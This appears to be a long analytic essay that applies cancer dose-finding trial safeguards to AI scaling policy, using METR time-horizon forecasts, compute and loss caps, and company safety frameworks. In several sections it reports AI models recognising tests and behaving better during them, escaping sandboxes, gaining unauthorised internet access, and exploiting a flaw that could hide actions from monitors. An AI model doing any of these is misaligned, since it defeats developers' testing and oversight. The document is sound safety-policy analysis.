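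The trend also depends on the list of tasks. The January update raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest. With the new list, the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 rose by 55% and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. From the same starting point of 320 minutes, the shorter doubling time raises the one-year projection from 25 hours to 37.

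In March, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had flattened recent models' curves and so inflated their 50% horizons. The correction lowered those horizons by up to 20%. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR's data file in October listed Opus 4.5 at about 4.9 hours, 8% below the January figure. With 4.9 hours as the starting point, the three projections become 18, 34 and 85 hours. The doubling times should also lengthen somewhat, because the correction affected early models less.

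Other reasonable analyses would lower the recent horizons further. METR found that alternative curves reduced them by up to 35%, and that allowing for errors in the estimated task lengths could lower the Opus 4.6 figure by 25 to 40%. Most of these results stay within the published intervals, but that is as much because the intervals are wide as because the estimates are robust.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of task length adds the same difficulty. Difficulty hardly changed for task lengths between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for an AI system than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Percentage increases in a drug dose are misleading in the same way where the toxicity curve is flat.

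METR's time horizon doubled about six and a half times between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5, and roughly half of those doublings fell in the easy stretch. This is a reason to expect slower growth afterwards, but no slowdown had appeared by the end of 2025. During that year the horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 320 minutes for Opus 4.5, and all of that rise was beyond the easy stretch.

### When the test runs out of hard tasks

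METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, none of which takes a person more than 30 hours. METR added the warning on 8 May 2026, together with its result for Claude Mythos Preview. All three one-year projections are above 16 hours, even after the March correction, so the tasks used to make the forecasts cannot show which of them was right.

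In a CRM trial, an overoptimistic estimate is at least tested against the next patient's outcome. A forecaster who has run out of hard tasks has to extrapolate further. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam describes a chart by Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which puts the best available models at 30 to 40 hours. If this refers to a 50% success rate, it is close to the middle projection. But Todd inferred the figure from Anthropic's internal index of benchmark scores, so it can't independently confirm the trend.

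### Forecasts that were too slow and too fast

METR's first paper on time horizons, in March 2025, found that they were doubling about every seven months. At that rate, the horizon would have grown 2.4-fold in the next nine months. It grew about sixfold, according to one of the paper's main authors, writing for METR (2026) in January. The author also thinks many people overstate the precision of these measurements.

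Others had expected too much in the same period. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalls reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so the eight-hour figure was 3.5 times too high. The size of a forecasting error can also depend on the version of the test, since GPT-5's horizon is 214 minutes on METR's revised task list, which reduces the error to a factor of 2.2.

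*AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress from the AI Futures Project, also predicted some advances too early. In August 2025, commenters replying to tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform* noted that the scenario implied a score of 85% on SWE-bench, a test of fixing software bugs, by the end of the month, while the best score was 75%. The scenario's faster-than-exponential curve also put the 80% time horizon at four hours by the end of 2025. GPT-5 managed only 25 minutes in August, and one commenter saw strong evidence against the curve. Naam puts the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at four hours in early 2026. On that measure the curve was a few months early, although it had looked wrong by a factor of nearly ten in August.

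A shorter interval gives a fairer test of the January trends. METR added Opus 4.6 to its page on 20 February 2026, within three months of the release of Opus 4.5. The slow, middle and fast trends predict that the corrected 4.9 hours would grow to 6.8, 7.9 and 10.0 hours after three months. METR measured 12 hours, above all three predictions. But when it left out the public tasks, about 15% of the total, the figure dropped to 7.2 hours, between the slow and middle trends.

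For most other models, leaving out the public tasks changed the horizon by only 5 to 10%. The difference for Opus 4.6 came almost entirely from a few research-engineering tasks on which it did very well. Anthropic said it had not trained the model on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects the result mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate. Including or excluding those tasks changes whether progress looks faster than the fastest trend or slower than the middle one.

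### From test tasks to real work

Naam mainly objects that time horizons describe a benchmark and have little to do with ordinary research. He uses figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. After he adjusted for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, the models handled tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with an 80% success rate. Estimates that convert general benchmark scores into METR horizons are 41 times as high for Google and 33 times as high for OpenAI. By this standard, the original *AI 2027* forecast is more than 100 times too high. Naam also finds that the gap at OpenAI widened between June and October.

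Part of the gap is a matter of definition, because METR's times come from skilled people who are new to the task, and an expert who knows the project can be up to ten times as fast. That still leaves a factor of three or four unexplained. METR has found that models do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check. On the other hand, researchers probably give models harder work as the models improve, which would hold down the measured success rate.

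These figures count more against reading a horizon as a literal length of working time than against the claim that models are improving quickly. They also show that a forecaster who converts one measure into another with a rule of thumb can start from a correct capability score and still get the conversion wrong by a factor of 30.

### When the trend itself changes

A successful trial does not change a drug's toxicity, but progress in AI can speed up further progress, because AI systems now do part of the research that produces their successors. METR spent 11 weeks investigating this at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that the company's benchmark index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI and is confident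 that faster growth in training computation did not cause it.

If the same speed-up applied to a time horizon that had been doubling every 131 days, a forecast at the old rate would still look fine after a month, when the true horizon would be only 16% higher than predicted. After a year, the true horizon would be 5.7 times the forecast.

Few people seem to have expected a change of this size. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration and that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. (RSI, or recursive self-improvement, means AI systems developing their own successors.) He adds that the public models alone could also be read as showing one jump at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. The acceleration is clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models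 are included, so forecasters outside the company had incomplete data.

The cause of the acceleration is still in dispute. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of it. The cause matters for the next forecast because spending can level off, while a feedback loop might strengthen. Outsiders cannot settle the question from the published evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Nobody outside Anthropic and METR can make the kind of check that Oron and Hoff made when they refit the model of a completed cancer trial and discovered that its team had overruled it.

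The acceleration may also be narrower than a single index would show. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that progress had sped up on three metrics, mostly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can train models directly on the tasks. It found no acceleration on a fourth metric, though the data were limited. Progress may not have sped up as much on skills that are harder to check.

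### From capability to harm

Forecasters of harm from AI have nothing like a trial's series of yes-or-no outcomes at known doses. Harm depends on a model's capabilities, but also on who uses the model, what safeguards surround it and how well potential victims defend themselves. A new model is also more like a new dose level than a new patient. If developers release three successively stronger models without a serious incident, they have only one result at each of three levels, which rules out very little. Millions of uses of one model don't fix this, because they share the same flaws and safeguards and so are not independent. AI agents did carry out several hacks in 2026, but we can't estimate how steeply risk rises with capability from a handful of incidents with different causes.

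It is unclear which success rate such a curve should use. A company that wants to delegate work needs a model that succeeds nearly every time, while an attacker who can try repeatedly may need only one success. With a 10% chance per attempt, 20 independent attempts give an 88% chance of at least one success. But real attempts are not fully independent. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Repetition helps only with the mixed group, and METR's time horizon does not show which group a dangerous task would belong to.

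The 33-fold gap between benchmark estimates and office work at OpenAI gives some idea of how risky this last conversion is. Messy real-world conditions may make a model less dangerous than its test scores imply, but a forecaster who assumes so is again guessing the shape of one part of a curve from results on another part.

### How the error grows with the step

METR's fastest and slowest trends start from the same value and differ by a factor of 2^(t/161) after t days. (The unrounded doubling times are 88.6 and 196.5 days, and 1/88.6 − 1/196.5 = 1/161.) The gap is a factor of 1.5 after three months, 2.2 after six, 4.8 after a year and 23 after two years. Forecast errors in 2025 fit this pattern, since forecasts over five to nine months were 2.5 times too low in one case and 3.5 times too high in another.

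Over short steps, the larger problem is measuring the current model's ability. The top of METR's interval for Opus 4.5 is 4.3 times the bottom, and the trends take 11 months to diverge by that much. Some of this error cancels when a developer compares two models on the same tasks, because tasks that overstate one model's ability will often overstate the next one's, though Opus 4.6 was an exception. For a step of about three months, a developer should allow for an error of a factor of two in either direction. For a year, the plausible range in the January table is 10 to 211 hours, a factor of about 20, without allowing for a change in the trend.

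A short step also lets the developer test the new model and correct the forecast before taking the next. This works only while the tests include tasks the model fails. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

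## Writing the same safeguards into AI scaling rules

A trial protocol sets out its safeguards before the first patient enrolls, so the team must follow them even when the model's forecast is reassuring. An AI developer could do the same before its next training run. The table translates five trial safeguards into rules for AI scaling. These rules are inferences from the trials, and the companies' own policies use different terms.

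| In a CRM trial | Rule for AI scaling | What the developer measures | What triggers the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low first dose | Begin from a system already shown safe | That system's record under its current access and safeguards | A new model, tool or kind of access |
| No skipped levels | Cap the step, whatever the forecast | Distance from the last fully tested model | A planned model beyond the cap |
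| Cohorts | Finish many varied tests before the next step | Serious failures in independent tests | Too few tests, or any serious failure |
| No increase after a toxicity | Hold capability after a serious incident | Incidents of kinds listed in advance | One such incident |
| Stopping rule | Restrict or withdraw the current system if even that one fails | The current system's failure rate | A high probability that the rate is above the limit |

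### Where the next step begins

Researchers choose the lowest dose of a new drug using animal data. An AI developer usually has better evidence, from a previous model that many people have already used. But that evidence applies only to the conditions in which people used the model. A model that did no harm as a chat assistant may cause harm once it can run code or reach the internet.

The bladder cancer trial dealt with a similar problem by adding cisplatin in a separate step, after patients had taken the other two drugs together. A developer could likewise raise capability and access in separate steps. The new model would first run with the old model's permissions and safeguards, and would get wider access only after passing its tests under those conditions.

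The rule would also have to cover use inside the company. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), if the company decides that a model already in internal use could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than earlier ones, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. The company may have assessed the model earlier, but outsiders may learn of the move to a potentially riskier model only after it has happened.

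### Steps in effective compute

To cap the size of a step, a developer needs a scale to measure it. The first safety policies used effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms. If a new method gets the same result from half the computation, using it counts as doubling effective compute.

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) of September 2023 called for tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even mid-training, and every three months to monitor fine-tuning, the later training that adapts a model. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* quotes this rule. OpenAI pledged to test at every twofold increase during training, according to a passage quoted in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*. Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase and every three months of fine-tuning progress.

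The time between tests depends on how fast AI advances. Anthropic's current policy gives an example in which computation and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. If progress were twice as fast, effective compute would grow 81-fold in a year, as much as in two years at the original rate. The table applies both rates to the old intervals and to tests on a fixed calendar.

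| Testing rule | If effective compute grows 9-fold a year | If it grows 81-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Every 2x | A test every 3.8 months | Every 1.9 months |
| Every 4x | Every 7.6 months | Every 3.8 months |
| Every 6x | Every 9.8 months | Every 4.9 months |
| Every 3 months | A step of 1.7x between tests | 3x |
| Every 6 months | A step of 3x between tests | 9x |

A calendar becomes a weaker safeguard when progress speeds up. At the slower rate, a six-month calendar is stricter than the fourfold rule, but at the faster rate it allows a ninefold step, more than any of the three companies' original intervals did.

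All of these rules require tests, but none limits how much effective compute can increase from one model to the next. Under the fourfold rule, a company could still plan a model with 100 times the effective compute of the last one, provided it paused to test at 4, 16 and 64 times. Testing mid-run gives AI developers an advantage over doctors, who can't stop halfway through a dose to see how the patient is doing. But most of a run can still fall between two tests, because if the last pause comes at a quarter of the final compute, three quarters of the computation remains.

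Anthropic's original policy allowed for this with a safety buffer of 6x: warning tests should trigger while a model was still a factor of six short of a dangerous capability. A model that narrowly avoided triggering them could then grow fourfold before its next test and still be a factor of 1.5 short. This works only if the tests can be designed to trigger at the right distance. In an October 2024 compliance review, Anthropic admitted that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the buffer, because its techniques could not predict the buffer with confidence. It had relied on observation and rough predictions instead, and judged the risk minimal because capabilities were improving smoothly with scale.

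The same review reported that one round of tests had finished three days after the three-month deadline. In response, Anthropic extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed tests. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* objects that the new text was even looser, since Anthropic promised only to check "routinely" whether six months had passed or a fourfold increase had occurred.

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. The main text of the current version sets no interval in effective compute. Anthropic promises a Risk Report every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it publicly deploys a model it considers significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* adds "Tracked Capability Levels", which trigger an assessment before a model reaches a critical level, much as milder reactions can slow the first stage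 of a drug trial before anyone has a DLT.

A real cap would forbid any model with more than, say, twice the effective compute of the last fully tested one, however good the forecast looked. At ninefold growth a year, compute doubles in just under four months, roughly the period over which capability forecasts are uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. The twofold limit is an inference, and like the spacing of dose levels, it would need revising if a doubling suddenly raised risk.

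### Training loss as the dose scale

Effective compute is hard to measure because someone has to estimate how much computation each new algorithm saves. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), chief scientist Jakub Pachocki suggests "common limits" based on measurements including log-perplexity (the same as the loss), which developers can read directly from a model. Developers would commit not to cross a limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour, such as finding a successor to the current practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning.

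Pachocki puts GPT-3.5 at about 0.99 on this scale and GPT-4 at about 0.91. A later model, at about 0.76, began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. He expects more new capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68, but does not know what they will be and warns that developers may not be testing for them. In a dose-finding trial, this would be like expecting toxicity to rise suddenly somewhere above the highest dose tested, without knowing which side effect to look for.

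The METR analysis *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for 13 models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Going from 0.76 to the range that Pachocki mentions would take about three years at the old rate and five to six months at the new one.

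The change shows how a cap could supplement a forecast. Someone who extended the old line would have expected to have years to prepare for a step that now takes months. In six months at the new rate, the loss falls by 0.078, almost the whole gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so a company could take such a step between one six-monthly report and the next. A cap of 0.02 per step would have required a full round of tests about every 11 months before the change and every seven weeks after it, even if nobody had foreseen the acceleration.

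The loss also fails to capture much of the improvement in models' capabilities. The old rate implies a fall of only about 0.06 between the release of GPT-4 and February 2026, while the time horizons of leading models doubled more than six times over roughly the same period. Pachocki concedes that step-by-step reasoning made models far more capable without reducing their perplexity. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. He calls loss an excellent research tool but says it also misses gains from reinforcement learning, the later training that teaches models skills including writing code and solving science problems.

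Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much progress would continue under a fixed limit on loss, using reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. At a fixed loss, their scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index still rose 52% as fast as those of the best open models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the result carries over to the leading companies' models, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. A company barred from lowering its loss would also put more effort into the other methods.

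Two companies can't directly compare their numbers, either. Developers report the average loss per token, which is a word or part of a word. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic splits text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose one model has a loss of 0.80, and another predicts the same text equally well but uses 30% more tokens. The second model's loss would be 0.80/1.3, or 0.62, so it would already have passed a limit of 0.68 that the first had not reached. Measuring the loss per character would remove this difference, but the companies would still have to agree on a text, since OpenAI's figures come from its own codebase.

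The lowest possible loss on this text is also unknown. If it is 0.60, a fall from 0.76 to 0.70 removes 38% of the loss above that minimum, but if it is 0.30, the same fall removes 13%. Equal reductions in loss may therefore correspond to very different gains in capability, and Pachocki expects small improvements near the minimum to bring larger gains.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) conclude in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that such a limit would be good, but less good than other ways of slowing development. They also worry that developers could game it, for example by building an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z, which would presumably predict ordinary text badly enough to comply with the limit. However, a METR staff member quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) considers perplexity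 a much better guide than raw computation, because a large part of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computation more efficiently.

None of these measures is as exact as a dose in milligrams. A developer could partly compensate by capping several at once, such as effective compute, loss and a capability index, and stopping at whichever cap it reached first. It could then take a large step unnoticed only by evading every cap, although a dangerous ability that none of the measures reflects would still go undetected.

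### What 300 clean test runs support

Once a model is within the cap, the developer has to decide how many tests it must pass. The bound for zero events gives a starting point. If 300 independent runs produce no serious failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099

or just under 1%. Lower limits need far more runs.

| Failure rate to rule out, at 95% confidence | Clean independent runs needed |
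|---|---|
| Above 10% | 29 |
| Above 1% | 299 |
| Above 0.1% | 2,995 |
| Above 0.01% | 29,956 |

An AI developer can run 3,000 automated tests far more easily than doctors can recruit 3,000 patients. But the developer also needs a much lower limit on the failure rate, because a model that is given 100,000 tasks a day and fails at 1% of them fails 1,000 times a day.

The bound also assumes that runs are independent, which is harder to achieve with software than with patients. Suppose the 300 runs consist of ten attempts at each of 30 different tasks, and the model either always fails a task or never does. There are then only 30 independent results, and the bound rises from 1% to 9.5%. In METR's tests, GPT-5 either always failed or always succeeded on about two thirds of the longer tasks. A rule should therefore count distinct situations rather than runs, and different teams should design those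 situations, because a team that overlooks a kind of failure will overlook it in every test it designs.

The result applies to one model under the conditions of the test. Another 300 clean runs would tighten the bound on that model's failure rate but give no information about the next model, which may fail in ways that the present one can't. New tools or users can also change the same model's failure rate. In a drug trial, extra patients at level 2 also leave the risk at level 3 uncertain, but a curve with some basis in biology connects the two levels, and no one has a comparable curve relating AI capability to harm.

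Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Anthropic's policy warns that models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing, and Pachocki expects them to become more aware of evaluation. Suppose a model would fail in 10% of real uses but behaves well whenever it recognises a test, which it does 95% of the time. It then fails 0.5% of test runs and has a 22% chance of completing 300 without a failure. If it recognises 99% of tests, that chance rises to 74%. More runs of the same kind would help only slowly, so the developer needs tests that the model can't distinguish from real work, or records of real work.

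The CRM has no remedy for this problem because patients' bodies don't change their reactions to suit the protocol. The closest medical practice is hiding from patients whether they are receiving the drug, which addresses their expectations rather than deliberate deception.

Developers also rely on judgement when tests become too easy. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Rather than rely on those assessments alone, it published a report on the model's potential for sabotage. A stricter rule would have counted a test as failed once it could no longer rule out the capability.

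### Holding capability after an incident

A coherent trial never raises the dose directly after a toxicity. The matching AI rule would forbid a developer to train or deploy a more capable model after a serious incident until the current model had repeated its tests without another incident. Several pauses in 2026 partly matched this rule.

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused its frontier training in August and moved resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company again stopped training its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that reinforcement learning and internal use resumed on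 1 October, which puts the start of the pause at 20 September.

Before restarting, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and faulty settings that let them escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws, improved its monitoring and its ability to shut models down, and barred internet access. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors.

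These terms include something like a lower dose, because models without internet access can do less harm. But the length of a pause does not determine whether the dose rises afterwards. At the 2026 rate, loss falls by about 0.005 in 11 days, a small fraction of the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The pause would have held the dose in the CRM's sense only if the next model had been no more capable than the one before the incident until the repaired safeguards had a clean record. The published terms concern security, and a resumed training run generally produces a more capable model.

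OpenAI also decided for itself when the repairs were sufficient. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents prevent hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. A clinical trial's safety committee would normally see the data before agreeing to continue the trial.

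On 30 November, Anthropic paused a different part of the process, the general release of new advanced models, so that safety and security measures could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, CNN). This protects the public from a new model's direct effects, but by itself it does not stop a company from training stronger models or using them internally. Anthropic's unreleased models were the ones that made the recent acceleration clear. The company had stated in April that it remained free to pause in any circumstances it thought appropriate, but the CRM's rule is stronger because it takes effect without anyone having to choose it.

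An automatic rule needs a list of serious incidents, written before the first one happens. Unauthorised access to an outside system by a model might count as serious, while a failed attempt might be treated like a milder reaction in a trial and call for more tests. The rule would also have to specify who can reclassify an incident. The rViscumin committee decided after 15 more patients that an early reaction counted as a DLT had not been one, and a company under commercial pressure would have more reason to make a similar change.

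The rules can specify how many runs are required before a return to normal. To rule out a failure rate above 1% after one failure, a developer needs 473 runs in total, compared with 299 if there were no failures. The developer may argue that it has fixed the cause and can restart the count from zero. That is reasonable if the fix works, but someone outside the team that made the fix should confirm it.

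Harm can also be discovered too late for these safeguards to work. A trial protocol counts a side effect as a DLT if it occurs within a set period, often a few weeks. OpenAI has been reviewing its models' activity since the attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July, and by late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity tied to its agents. Some of them presumably learned of it long after it happened. If a company discovers an incident after it has trained the next model, a ban on the next increase comes too late, so the rule should also apply to the newer model. Discovering such incidents requires complete records of what the models did, which is one reason to worry about a flaw that could hide hundreds of actions.

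### When the current system fails

A trial stops if even the lowest dose is probably too toxic. In the equivalent case, an AI scaling rule would have to require the developer to restrict or withdraw the current model, because cancelling only the next one would leave the current one in use.

The CRM's stopping rule carries over almost unchanged:

stop if P(failure rate > limit | data) ≥ 0.90

Suppose the limit is 1%, the developer runs 300 independent tests, and the prior treats every failure rate as equally likely. The probability that the true rate is above the limit is 81% after four serious failures and 92% after five. The model would therefore stay in use after four serious failures and stop after five.

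That tolerance makes sense in a cancer trial, which accepts some DLTs because the patients are very ill, have agreed to take part and may benefit from the same dose that harms them. Most people whom an AI system could harm haven't agreed to the risk, and nobody would choose a target rate for catastrophes. The rule suits failures that are frequent and limited, such as an agent deleting a user's files. For the most serious kinds of failure, the developer should stop after a single confirmed case, and should also stop if it can't show that the risk is low.

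Someone also has to apply the rule. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. The board and an independent trust must also approve it if the case depends heavily on the marginal risk argument that Anthropic's models add little to the dangers other developers' models already pose.

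Both arrangements resemble a dose committee that can choose a higher or lower dose than the model recommends. A rule that let leaders overrule their advisers only to be more cautious would do more harm to a company than to a trial, because a rival may move ahead during a false alarm.

### Rivals and the cost of small steps

Patients in a trial are at risk only from the dose they receive, and the trial team does not raise that dose in response to another company raising the dose of a different drug. With AI, the least careful developer can harm people even when others are careful, so one company's restraint protects them only partly.

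Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to keeping its own models' risk acceptable whatever its rivals did. It rewrote the policy in February, arguing that if it paused while others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. The company keeps a set of recommendations for the whole industry but says it cannot commit to following them alone. It promises to delay development and deployment if it is clearly in the lead with a model that could automate AI research. The delay would last until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

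The other two companies have similar provisions. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* says that its measures would protect society effectively only if all relevant organisations provided similar protection.

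The argument has some force, but it weakens the safeguards when they matter most. If two companies are level, neither has a significant lead, so a rule like Anthropic's would not require either to delay, even if both would prefer to. A regulator could remove this problem by applying the same cap to both. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for legislation including risk assessments, outside testing, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and measures to pace the frontier. He still considers a complete halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic also plans a policy framework on the speed of research.

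Small steps slow a developer down even when it has no rivals. To increase effective compute 81-fold, a developer needs seven steps with a twofold cap, four with a fourfold cap and three with a sixfold cap. If every step required a separate month of tests with training stopped, the twofold cap would add seven months and the sixfold cap three. Amodei expects AI to bring great benefits in medicine and in reducing poverty. If he is right, some people would miss those benefits during the extra four months, much as the early trial patients who received too little of the drug missed its benefits.

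The rViscumin trial limited this delay by treating one patient at each of its low doses. Similarly, an AI developer can save a copy of a model mid-run and test it while training continues. Automated tests might then add little delay, because the developer would stop training only if a result was bad or late. Tests that need people, such as a long attempt by outside experts to defeat the safeguards, take more time and matter more near a dangerous capability. A developer could therefore take quick, lightly tested steps while early-warning tests are far from triggering, and slower steps as they get closer, just as some trials move from single patients to cohorts of three. This would save time only if the warning comes early enough, and Anthropic tried to determine how early it would come but could not do so with confidence.
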